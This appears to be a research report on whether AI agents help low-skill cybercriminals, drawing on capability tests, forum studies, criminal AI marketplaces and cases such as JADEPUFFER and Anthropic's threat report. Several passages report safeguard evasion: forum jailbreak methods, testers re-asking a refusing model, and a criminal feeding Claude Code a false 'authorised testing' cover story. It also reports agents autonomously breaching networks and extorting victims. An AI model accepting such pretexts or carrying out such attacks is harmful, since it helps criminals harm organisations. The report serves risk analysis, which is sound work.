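Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, analysed a three-day contest with 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from agents while less-skilled teams did worse with them, which contradicts the idea that beginners gain most. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the less-skilled teams that used it may have been weaker to begin with than those that didn't. But the result fits Yu and colleagues' evidence that users have to steer the AI.

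### Tests of AI working alone

The RAND trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, whereas people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder chains in eight hours. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

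Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They didn't test this on novices, and they acknowledge that some people would find the installation daunting. They saw one model take advantage of what another model had already done to a target, so testers who don't reset the target between runs may overrate the second model.

A capability test, in which the AI works alone, has no human participants or control group, so it doesn't measure uplift. It can still give a minimum for what a beginner could do with the agent. If an agent succeeds alone in 90% of attempts, a beginner who can set it up and get past its safeguards should succeed about as often by letting it run without interfering. Hack The Box's results suggest that weaker users may well interfere. If the agent fails alone, as it did on Yu and colleagues' internal machines, only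 a trial can show what a person could add.

The results of these tests have changed quickly. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), from a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, reported no evidence yet that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help. AISI later tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text that models process, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. Raising it required no technical skill, so a beginner with money can buy some of what an expert would contribute.

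AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier networks, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. For comparison, the access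 broker Aleksei Volkov charged up to $1,000 for a way into one network.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports a similar jump in tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, although this makes the tests much more expensive and the results dependent on the defenders' skill. The lack of defenders matters a great deal for judging whether a beginner could attack a bank, but less for small businesses, which beginners are more likely to attack and which seldom have anyone watching for intruders.

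### Models that criminals can run themselves

Criminals can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but they can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it themselves. The date when open-weight models gain an ability is therefore a better guide to criminal use than the date when the leading closed models gain it.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, which puts open models that month roughly level with the closed models of late March or April.

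AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but that it was well behind the strongest American closed models.

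Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. Open models were also cheaper. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek also got less far. For beginners who avoid the big AI companies, the main drawback is therefore weaker capability, and they can close part of that gap a few months later by downloading a newer model.

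### From a success rate to a number of criminals

The skill-threshold model requires the uplift u in standard deviations of skill, and a trial gives success rates. The inverse of the normal curve, Φ⁻¹, converts one into the other:

u = Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)

With the invented rates of 20% and 38%, u is −0.31 − (−0.84), or about 0.54. In the earlier population of 100,000, where the crime requires a skill of 2, this shift would raise the number of people who qualify from 2,280 to about 7,160. The same 18-point gain implies a different shift at other starting rates.

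| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Shift in skill (u) | People who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.6 | 0.91 | 13,700 |
| 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 0.54 | 7,160 |
| 40% | 58% | 1.45 | 0.46 | 6,120 |

The conversion also enlarges the trial's uncertainty. In the earlier example, with 39 novices per group, the interval of −2 to +38 points would correspond to anywhere from about 1,900 people, slightly fewer than without AI, to about 17,000.

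A more serious problem is choosing whose uplift to use. People just below a bar of 2 standard deviations are far more skilled than average, so they probably resemble RAND's technical participants more than its novices. If AI raised their success rate from 40% to 45%, u would be 0.13 and about 3,060 people would qualify, a rise of 34%. Novices' larger uplift would matter more for easier crimes, where the bar is lower.

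The formula breaks down if AI succeeds every time, because u becomes infinite. AI had reached that point on the RAND challenges by spring 2026. When AI always succeeds against a system, breaking in is no longer a barrier to anyone who can run the agent, and entry depends on the next obstacle.

Trials leave out most of those obstacles. No participant has to choose a victim worth attacking, persuade it to pay, launder the money or avoid arrest. Hughes and colleagues identify the tedious work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a main barrier to expanding a criminal business. A simple correction multiplies the trial's success rate by the chance of completing each missing step:

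chance of profit = p(break-in) × p(good victim) × p(paid and laundered) × p(not caught)

If the last three steps had success rates of 50%, 20% and 90% (invented figures), the chance of completing all three would be 9%. If AI raised the chance of breaking in from 20% to 38%, the chance of profit would then rise from 1.8% to 3.4%. The relative uplift would still be 1.9-fold, but the absolute uplift would be 1.6 percentage points instead of 18.

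Even the relative figure is too high if the people who need AI to break in are also worse at the later steps. If they do half as well at those steps, the overall chance of profit is 2.6% and the relative uplift falls to 1.45. It falls further if launderers can't take on more customers. Many of LockBit's affiliates built an attack and still earned no ransom, even though they had the backing of a feared brand, which a beginner working alone lacks.

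Trials also fix how long people try, and criminals decide that for themselves. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which concerns the synthesis of dangerous pathogens, allows for this. It combines the probability of success p(t) after t hours with f(t), the distribution of the time that people invest. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then

P = ∫ f(t) p(t) dt

and the uplift is the difference in risk with and without AI.

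Suppose that 80% of beginners at a hypothetical cybercrime give up after 8 hours and 20% persist for 200. Without AI, 5% of the first group and 40% of the second succeed, or 12% overall. With AI, 15% and 50% succeed, or 22% overall. An eight-hour trial would show AI tripling the success rate, but the overall rate would rise by only a little over 80%, because the persistent beginners would have learned much of the skill anyway.

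### Published risk models

The most detailed attempt to get from test scores to crime is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the French non-profit SaferAI. They model nine kinds of attack, and calculate the yearly damage from each as

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small gains compound in this formula. If AI raised each of the four by 20%, risk would roughly double (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

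The method, detailed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts with an estimate of each quantity when criminals use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how the quantities would change if AI models could do tasks of a given difficulty on standard tests. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of total risk. Nine security experts made their estimates for one of the nine attacks in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models posing as experts.

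In seven of the nine models, 2025 AI increased the risk. It didn't consistently help low-skill attackers more than skilled ones, and none of the four quantities alone accounted for most of the increase. Both results are educated guesses rather than observations, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The number of attackers matters most for market entry, and it was among the quantities the human experts disagreed about most. They agreed much better about probabilities of success, which can't exceed 100%. The language models agreed with the humans on the probabilities but usually predicted less uplift in the other quantities. So the risk models are least reliable for studying market entry, and asking more experts would not help much without data on how many people take up crime.

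Murray and colleagues acknowledge the standard objection that capability test scores leave out what attackers want, how well the target defends itself and everything else between a skill and a crime. Their formula includes these factors but relies mostly on expert judgement to estimate them. Market data could replace some of that judgement. Counts of new groups can help estimate the number of attackers, leak sites and police reports the number of attempts, and payment records the damage. Trials can help estimate the chance of success.

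Market data show how criminals behave but not why. Controlled trials can measure the effect of AI, though not on criminals' actual behavior. By suggesting when an effect should begin, they can help narrow down which market changes AI might have caused.

RAND found that the chatbots of 2025 gave little uplift on whole attacks. By April 2026 agents could do the same attacks cheaply, and in June an open-weight model roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks. If beginners stay out of cybercrime because they can't break into systems, most of the extra entry due to AI should come from spring 2026 onwards, with more after June as criminals adopt open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. An increase in new groups during 2024 or 2025 would need another explanation, unless AI helped beginners in some way that these trials didn't test.

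## What criminal forums show about novices using AI

If AI agents began to give beginners real help in spring 2026, as the trials suggest, we would expect some of those beginners to have written about it on open criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues, who also devised the vibercrime and stand-alone complex scenarios, conducted the largest study of what forum members write about AI.

### The CrimeBB study

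Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. The posts cover subjects that include hacking, stolen accounts, cheating at video games, search-engine fraud and romance scams. The researchers kept every thread that began in November 2022 or later and contained a search term such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model". This gave them 97,895 threads, the latest from December 10, 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words.

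To follow changes over time, the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings. It found 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI, and none of the 11 ever had more than 100 threads in a month. But in a check on six boards devoted to AI, the model failed to assign 43.7% of threads to any topic.

The researchers closely read 3,203 threads to find out what people did with AI. They drew 300 at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 from across the topics. They used an AI classifier running on an open-weight OpenAI model to pick the other 2,603. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

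The classifier sorted every thread under one of five labels. One label, for people who said AI had helped them overcome a barrier, comes very close to a definition of uplift, and the classifier gave it to 106 threads. When the researchers read the threads it had picked, they found that about 80% concerned AI and coding, but the specific label was almost always wrong. The study therefore can't show how many novices overcame a barrier, and its findings about novices rest on the researchers' reading.

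The classifier favoured long discussions of AI coding, and Hughes and colleagues say that its threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture of the forums. The random sample corrected this skew, but it had only 300 threads. Even if none of them had described a novice succeeding with AI, the true share could be as high as about 1% (3/300, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% interval), or nearly 1,000 threads. A few dozen capable newcomers would matter in ransomware, which gains only about that many brands in a quarter.

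Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The extra 77,000 arrived at about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some may come from forums or older posts that the archive added in the meantime, but talk about AI probably did grow a great deal. For the extension they read 575 threads, 548 of them picked by the classifier, so the evidence for 2026, when AI agents became good enough to matter, is the thinnest part of the study.

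### Novices, skilled users and safeguards

From 2023, sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had special training in crime and no safeguards. Forum members mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or reported that the tools couldn't write working code without expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. When one well-publicised product closed, people who said they were its developers admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and ran on a model that anyone could download. Interest in Dark AI declined after early 2024, and members turned to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream chatbots.

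Getting past models' safeguards also became harder. By late 2024, members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some moved to open-weight models on their own computers, which they found slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold beginners back, even though determined people can get past them. This agrees with the RAND trial, in which models refused requests from half the people who had AI. But the complaint about open-weight models may soon be out of date, because GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, came out only weeks before the data end.

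Skilled members reported the clearest benefits, saving time on ordinary programming, often for legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Many argued that AI was useless to anyone who couldn't tell which part of the code had broken. In early 2025 one member posted a method for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Another replied that security analysts would celebrate such work because it made their job so easy. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of AI finding new software flaws or making malware harder to detect. Beginners still did better with ready-made scripts than with AI, and many had come as much for company, which a chatbot can't replace, as for knowledge.

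From January 2026, members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. But a new kind of thread also became common, in which someone announced a finished AI-assisted program and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some of these people may have been unable to write the program without AI, in which case they did get uplift and their next barrier was finding customers. The study doesn't report how many were beginners.

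Hughes and colleagues' conclusions shifted slightly as the data grew, though their view of beginners did not change. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which announced the peer-reviewed version for a June 2026 workshop, summed up the message to industry as "don't panic yet". In the peer-reviewed version, they wrote that criminals were not widely using AI to multiply their skill in writing cybercrime code, and that even complaints about "vibercriminals" might exaggerate the disruption. The updated version omits the remark about vibercriminals and describes AI coding as widespread since January, but effective only for people who already have skills.

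### Would a trade in AI help have appeared?

The argument that AI has done little for beginners depends on the near absence of a forum trade in help with AI-based attacks. In the past, when criminals got useful but awkward tools, others soon sold them help, and that trade grew into cybercrime-as-a-service. If beginners were getting reliable results from AI, Hughes and colleagues would expect to see people selling prompts, adapted tools and tutorials, and boasting about their success. Up to the end of 2025, they found a trade in chatbot accounts and methods for evading safeguards, but almost nothing that would help someone carry out an attack. Nobody seemed to be selling AI agents to run a booter, manage a botnet or cash out.

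How much this absence proves depends on how likely it would be if AI did help. Let p be the probability, before looking at the forums, that AI helps beginners a lot. Let a be the chance of seeing no trade if it does help and b the chance of seeing none if it doesn't. Then

P(AI helps, given no trade) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI helps low-skill attackers, and a 90% chance of seeing no trade in AI tools if it doesn't. If a successful tool would have an 80% chance of leading to a visible trade, seeing none lowers the probability that AI helps from 50% to 18%. If that chance is only 30%, because most of the trade would take place out of sight, the probability falls only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement about the study is largely about how likely a successful tool is to lead to a visible trade.

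The forums give the best reason to think that a is low. Where AI did help, members described their methods at length. They explained how to fill websites with AI-written pages and produce e-books for sale, and one romance scammer described answering victims in a cloned voice in real time. Since members reported success in those trades, they might also have reported success in hacking.

CrimeBB may miss some successful uses of AI, because it covers only forums that anyone can join and people who make money from a method have a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues argue that some would still talk, for prestige or to sell the method. They accept that part of the community may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, but expect that news of a real breakthrough would reach the forums. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026),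 the security company Flashpoint found that much criminal AI tooling had left public view by mid-2026 and that criminals were running their own models privately.

AI is also making the forums less reliable as evidence. Members blame Google's AI summaries for falling traffic, and a shrinking forum is less likely to host a new trade. Some accounts post chatbot-written guides to build a reputation, so a fluent explanation of an attack no longer shows that the poster understands it.

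Another problem is that sellers of help prospered because earlier tools were hard to use, but a beginner can now ask a capable AI model for a tutorial. In the study, when forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, so no separate market developed. We should expect less trade in help as AI gets better and easier to use, so the test works worst in the most important case, when AI helps beginners a lot.

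Falling discussion is ambiguous for a similar reason. Threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think may reflect success, because members had worked out their methods and no longer needed to discuss them. Threads about Dark AI also declined, but the researchers interpret that as failure. Their reading of the threads supports both interpretations, but we could not tell success from failure using the thread counts alone.

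Some of the missing trade has since appeared. After January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw heavy demand for AI "skills", packaged instructions that teach an agent to do a particular job, with forum members both requesting and advertising them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes an expert who says that members of hacker forums regularly compare models and share strategies for writing prompts. That conflicts with the study, which found little prompt-sharing beyond ways round safeguards, though most of its evidence is older. A trade in skills doesn't show that beginners are the buyers, but by the study's own test, the forums gave less reason for reassurance in mid-2026 than in 2025. The study's data also stop before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

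### Smaller studies

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, whose work Hughes and colleagues summarise, read 160 forum threads that security companies had collected. They also found that criminals mostly tried to adapt mainstream AI and rarely succeeded with products made for crime. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* likewise concludes that criminals rarely succeed with these products, and explains that existing models are cheaper and more reliable than anything criminals could build.

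In a larger study of fraud, *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit. They ordered the communities by stage of a fraud, from hacking and stolen cards through forged documents to attacks on banks and money laundering, then searched for 32 AI-related terms.

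Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, or 0.30%. The monthly number rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but from a base of fewer than two a month. The hacking community produced 62% of the matches, while the community about banks had three matches and the one about laundering had five. If people discuss AI where they use it, they had barely used it for the steps that turn access into money. But the search terms did not include "AI" on its own, so the true share of posts and comments about AI is higher. Someone who used a chatbot to write to a bank would also have no reason to mention it.

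Sundriyal and colleagues also measured specialisation and found that 71.6% of 50,761 accounts posted about only one stage of fraud. Only 259 accounts posted about both banks and laundering, compared with about 890 if people had chosen communities at random. Eighty-nine accounts were active in all three of the later stages and at least one earlier one, and half of those were more than two years old.

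If AI lets one person do the work of several, the number of people doing so should grow, and more of them should be newcomers. Sundriyal and colleagues give one figure for all eight years, which can't show whether either change happened, but it would be easy to split their data at November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. People can post about a step without carrying it out, so the split would measure changes in what they discuss.

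### Counting adverts

Security companies that count AI products on criminal markets report much more dramatic results. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026 across Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, linked the growth of ready-made criminal services to newcomers needing less skill.

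A 39-fold rise in two months could reflect a real boom, but Halcyon may have added sources between the two months, or December may have been unusually quiet. Sellers also advertise in several places at once in case one closes, and automate their marketing with Telegram bots, so a handful of sellers could account for hundreds of posts.

It is also unclear what was counted. In Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy*, an analyst at another company gives the same figures, 38 and nearly 1,500, as a personal count of posts "about AI hacking tools", which could include news and discussion as well as adverts. Other companies' counts are not comparable. Group-IB reports that forum posts with AI keywords have risen 371% since 2019, and Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026.

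Even an accurate count of adverts would be weak evidence of what the tools can do. Herley and Florêncio made this argument in 2009 about Symantec, a security company that had added up the asking prices on criminal chat channels to get $276 million and put the potential value of the stolen cards at $5.3 billion. They objected that an offer is not a sale, and applied the same reasoning to a spam campaign whose results researchers had observed. The campaign would have made $8.75 billion if each of its 350 million emails had produced a sale, but it made only 28 sales, worth $2,731.

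They argued that in a market full of cheats, the people who advertise to strangers are those who want to cheat, newcomers looking for partners, and people with something that is easy to get but hard to turn into money. Someone who has failed at a crime may also find it easier to sell the equipment to people who haven't tried it yet.

The largest and cheapest category in Halcyon's breakdown is stolen or jailbroken accounts on ordinary AI services, which are easy to get. Several operators use the WormGPT name, and some take payment and supply nothing. Thieves stole the login details for one WormGPT service and posted them on the forum where its owner had been selling access.

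Buyers are better protected on today's forums than they were on the chat channels of 2009. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a 2026 review by the security company's researchers, describes sellers with years of positive feedback and forum sections where administrators settle complaints. Feedback and complaint handling protect buyers from some cheats, but they don't verify technical claims, and Sophos didn't test the tools either. In April 2026 the administrator of one forum advertised a program for hiding malware and said he had refined it with Claude Code. His post was almost identical to one that someone else had published on X the day before. Another seller presented an update to Cobalt Strike, a long-established tool for testing network security, as AI-enabled because users could now connect it to Claude.

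An advert is evidence that the seller expects to find buyers. A real jump in adverts would suggest that many criminals want AI tools and that sellers are competing to supply them. Adverts don't show whether beginners can do anything with the tools. To find that out, researchers would have to buy some and test them.

### What buyers received

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 25 adverts for 14 malicious AI services. One seller had posted 11 of the adverts. The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. Three of their ten purchases therefore failed, which puts the share of cheats in this small market at about 30%. That is lower than the 80% in Herley and Florêncio's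 illustration, but it is based on actual purchases.

The table shows the seven services with dollar prices. Lin and colleagues asked each one for malicious code and phishing emails, then measured the share of the code that compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a running program, and the share of the emails that were easy to read. Quality had no clear connection with price, as one would expect when buyers can't judge a product before buying it.

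| Service | Price in 2023 | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 87% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues asked all nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. In a survey with 83 valid responses, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, but only 69% of those from real campaigns that predated these AI models. The AI-made emails were more often crude demands for account details than the real ones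 were.

Lin and colleagues write that such services let people with limited skills produce complicated attacks, but their own exploit test hardly supports this claim. Their results date from 2023, when most of the services ran on GPT-3.5 or older OpenAI models, so they can't show what a buyer would get now.

By March 2024, 24 of the 25 adverts were still online, but only four of the nine services still worked. Three of the others had stopped when OpenAI retired the models behind them. Counting adverts at that point would have overstated how many products still worked. Revenue can also mislead. WormGPT's known cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in under two months of 2023, but it was one of the services that took Lin and colleagues' money and supplied nothing.

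The market has since changed, though companies disagree about how. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that a handful of established sellers have replaced short-lived products. That would mean suppliers have become more concentrated, as Garg and Dev predicted. But Trend Micro also finds many copycats of WormGPT, so counting by brand would make the market look more concentrated than it is. Rapid7 says takedowns, fraud and rebranding make prices highly volatile, and that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI are often still the default at the cheap end. Computer Weekly reports Kaiser's view that competitive prices and a free basic version of WormGPT leave no financial barrier to entry. Money was not much of a barrier before either, since the LockBit builder was free.

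### Prices and jobs

Sellers' claims are unreliable, but what criminals pay for and whom they try to hire may show more about how they divide the work. Falling prices would suggest that AI is replacing specialists, while new kinds of jobs would suggest that it is creating new ones.

Coding is the clearest case of falling prices. After January 2026, many forum members reported lower prices for software services and less freelance work, though much of the lost work was legal. In the make-or-buy model, customers may now be writing the code themselves, which would mean less specialisation. But existing programmers may also be working faster and charging less, or many beginners with AI may have entered the market. One member complained in late 2025 that everyone who could get an AI to produce a few projects was now posing as an experienced web developer. A count of sellers would help distinguish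 these explanations, since it should rise if many beginners are entering and fall if customers are doing the work themselves, but Hughes and colleagues don't provide one.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of AI-made images over time could measure how well safeguards work, because people have little reason to pay for what a mainstream chatbot makes on request. In spring 2023, a forum member offered fake nude images of real people for $1 each, or 50 for $40. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people. Comparing prices from before and after would be a simple test of the idea. The same method could work for hacking help if criminals sold it in standard units, but they mostly don't.

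Sophos also noticed more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists from January 2026, and people who had previously recruited programmers and social engineers were now advertising for prompt engineers. Together with the demand for skills, this suggests that some criminals find AI so hard to use that they would rather pay someone else to do it. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that an agent needed frequent direction from its user, and it points to more specialisation. It is also evidence against large uplift for beginners, who would not need to hire specialists if AI gave anyone expert results.

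Data analysis is becoming a service as well. The operators of Leak Bazaar, the marketplace for data stolen in ransomware attacks, say they use machine learning to discard useless files and sort the rest, so customers can buy only the files they want. Lyne and MacColl predicted a service of this kind. According to Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware*, the ransomware group TITAN AI Team promotes AI analysis of stolen data as one of its main abilities, which is partly branding. Nobody has tested either claim. If the claims are true, AI is helping established criminals get more value from the data they already steal, which would not bring in newcomers.

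Forum members also worry about their own work. Threads about AI and employment increased sharply in 2025, and many of the posters had legal jobs in IT. By 2026 some described doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the arrival of displaced programmers may become AI's largest effect on cybercrime. Older posts could help distinguish these programmers from novices using AI, since a member who discussed programming problems in 2019 did not learn to program from a chatbot.

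## What documented cases of AI-assisted crime show

A documented case records at least part of a crime, unlike forum posts, which mostly show what people say about AI. Five questions help decide whether a case is evidence of uplift to low-skill attackers.

1. Who was the offender?
2. What could they do before they used AI?
3. Which steps did AI perform?
4. Would a tool they could have bought or copied have done the same job?
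5. What harm followed?

Published accounts usually describe the AI's steps at length but give far less space to the offender's earlier skill and the available alternatives, the two factors that determine the baseline H in the uplift ratio. Harm matters too, because someone who builds ransomware that nobody uses has gained an ability without adding to crime.

### A ransomware seller and a data thief

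Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains the clearest public claim of uplift to a low-skill criminal. It describes someone in Britain who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the program, $800 for a full kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that disguises malware. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not write working encryption or debug the code without Claude, but it judged the finished malware capable. It banned the account.

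Anthropic could read the ransomware seller's requests to Claude, which are better evidence of skill than the finished program. Competent programmers may also hand a whole job to a chatbot, so the seller's apparent inability to fix faults is more telling than the requests for code. Without Claude, the seller could have repackaged Babuk's source code or the LockBit 3.0 builder, both of which were free by January 2025. Claude's main contribution was probably a new program that defenders' detection rules for the leaked ones would miss.

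Anthropic does not name any buyers or victims. The seller would not have appeared on a leak site because they were a supplier. If customers had attacked companies under their own names, one person's use of AI could have added several groups to the count of groups, even if none of those groups' members had used a chatbot.

Another criminal in Anthropic's document did far more damage, using Claude Code to steal data from what may have been 17 or more organisations in about a month and demanding $75,000 to $500,000 from victims. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and worked out how much to demand. But the criminal had written it a file of preferred methods, with a cover story about authorised security testing, which suggests prior experience. Anthropic argues that one operator can now have the impact of a whole team. If so, specialisation would fall even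 if no beginners entered the market.

### FunkSec and Black Basta

FunkSec, a young ransomware group, is a more familiar example of AI helping beginners. Its code contained better English than its members wrote elsewhere. In a January 2025 study, Check Point Research judged its operators inexperienced and thought that AI had helped them write their ransomware. The group named more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other group that month. However, much of the data it published came from older leaks, and it sometimes demanded ransoms as low as $10,000. By July 2025 the group had stopped, and the security company Avast released a free decryption tool.

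FunkSec's members seem to have been real beginners, and AI plausibly supplied some of their code. However, they could have gotten better-tested ransomware free from a leaked builder. The harm they did is also unclear, because the group reused data leaked by others and may not have attacked everyone it named. Even so, it posted more victims in December 2024 than any other ransomware group.

By contrast, Black Basta's members were already capable, used ChatGPT for routine work, and would have done most of their damage without AI. In one leaked chat described in KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), a member rejected standard phishing templates in favour of short messages that read like a note from a colleague. A chatbot can easily write such a note, but members also studied stolen email threads and chose victims by their value.

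### JADEPUFFER and the problem of getting paid

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, July 2026) describes a database extortion attack in which an AI agent apparently did everything from the break-in to the ransom note. Clark's employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, named the attacker JADEPUFFER. Sysdig had good reason to think a language model was in control. The commands contained a running commentary on their purpose, and the attacker diagnosed and fixed failures in 31 seconds and reacted to the meaning of text planted on the system.

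The extortion in the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack could not have worked. The attacker encrypted the victim's files without keeping the keys, so nobody could have restored them, and the ransom note gave a sample payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel compares these mistakes to an amateur's. He also complains that second-hand reports used the name JADEPUFFER for the software and left out the person directing it.

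This is probably the best example of AI enabling an unskilled person to carry out a break-in. An access broker could have sold the operator a way into a network, but not an agent to carry out the rest of the attack. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (August 2026) reported that ready-made kits of this sort were not yet on sale on dark-web markets. The free LockBit builder would have handled the encryption better than the AI did, because it produces a working key. The planted text suggests that the target was partly a decoy, so the attack may not have harmed any business.

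The operator's first failure may not be typical of the later activity. After Sysdig published its findings, JADEPUFFER returned to the same server with a purpose-built ransomware program instead of the improvised scripts. Either the operator learned quickly or a better-prepared person took over, but Sysdig's evidence doesn't show which.

*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes two other hackers who broke into organizations but struggled to make money from the access. One used several language models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. AI had raised their chance of breaking in but done little for the later steps needed to profit.

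### FulcrumSec and the value of stolen data

FulcrumSec, an extortion group that appeared in autumn 2025, uses AI mainly after it has broken in. Uren reports that the group claims 25 victims and gets in by simple means, such as exposed passwords and unpatched programs. It then uses language models to search the stolen files for material to use in negotiations.

GuidePoint Security examined in detail one of these cases, in which FulcrumSec used a language model to find people who appeared in several of a victim's databases. According to Cybersecurity Dive, GuidePoint thought this implausible without AI, inside knowledge of the databases or prolonged human attention. More generally, GuidePoint believes that AI makes repeatable work easier but has not produced new methods of attack.

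A patient person could have analyzed the stolen files, and a DragonForce affiliate could have bought a similar service. The help could still matter, because a small group that can steal a terabyte of files but has nobody to read them may be unable to make a living without cheap analysis. Too little has been published about FulcrumSec's members to show whether they were new to crime.

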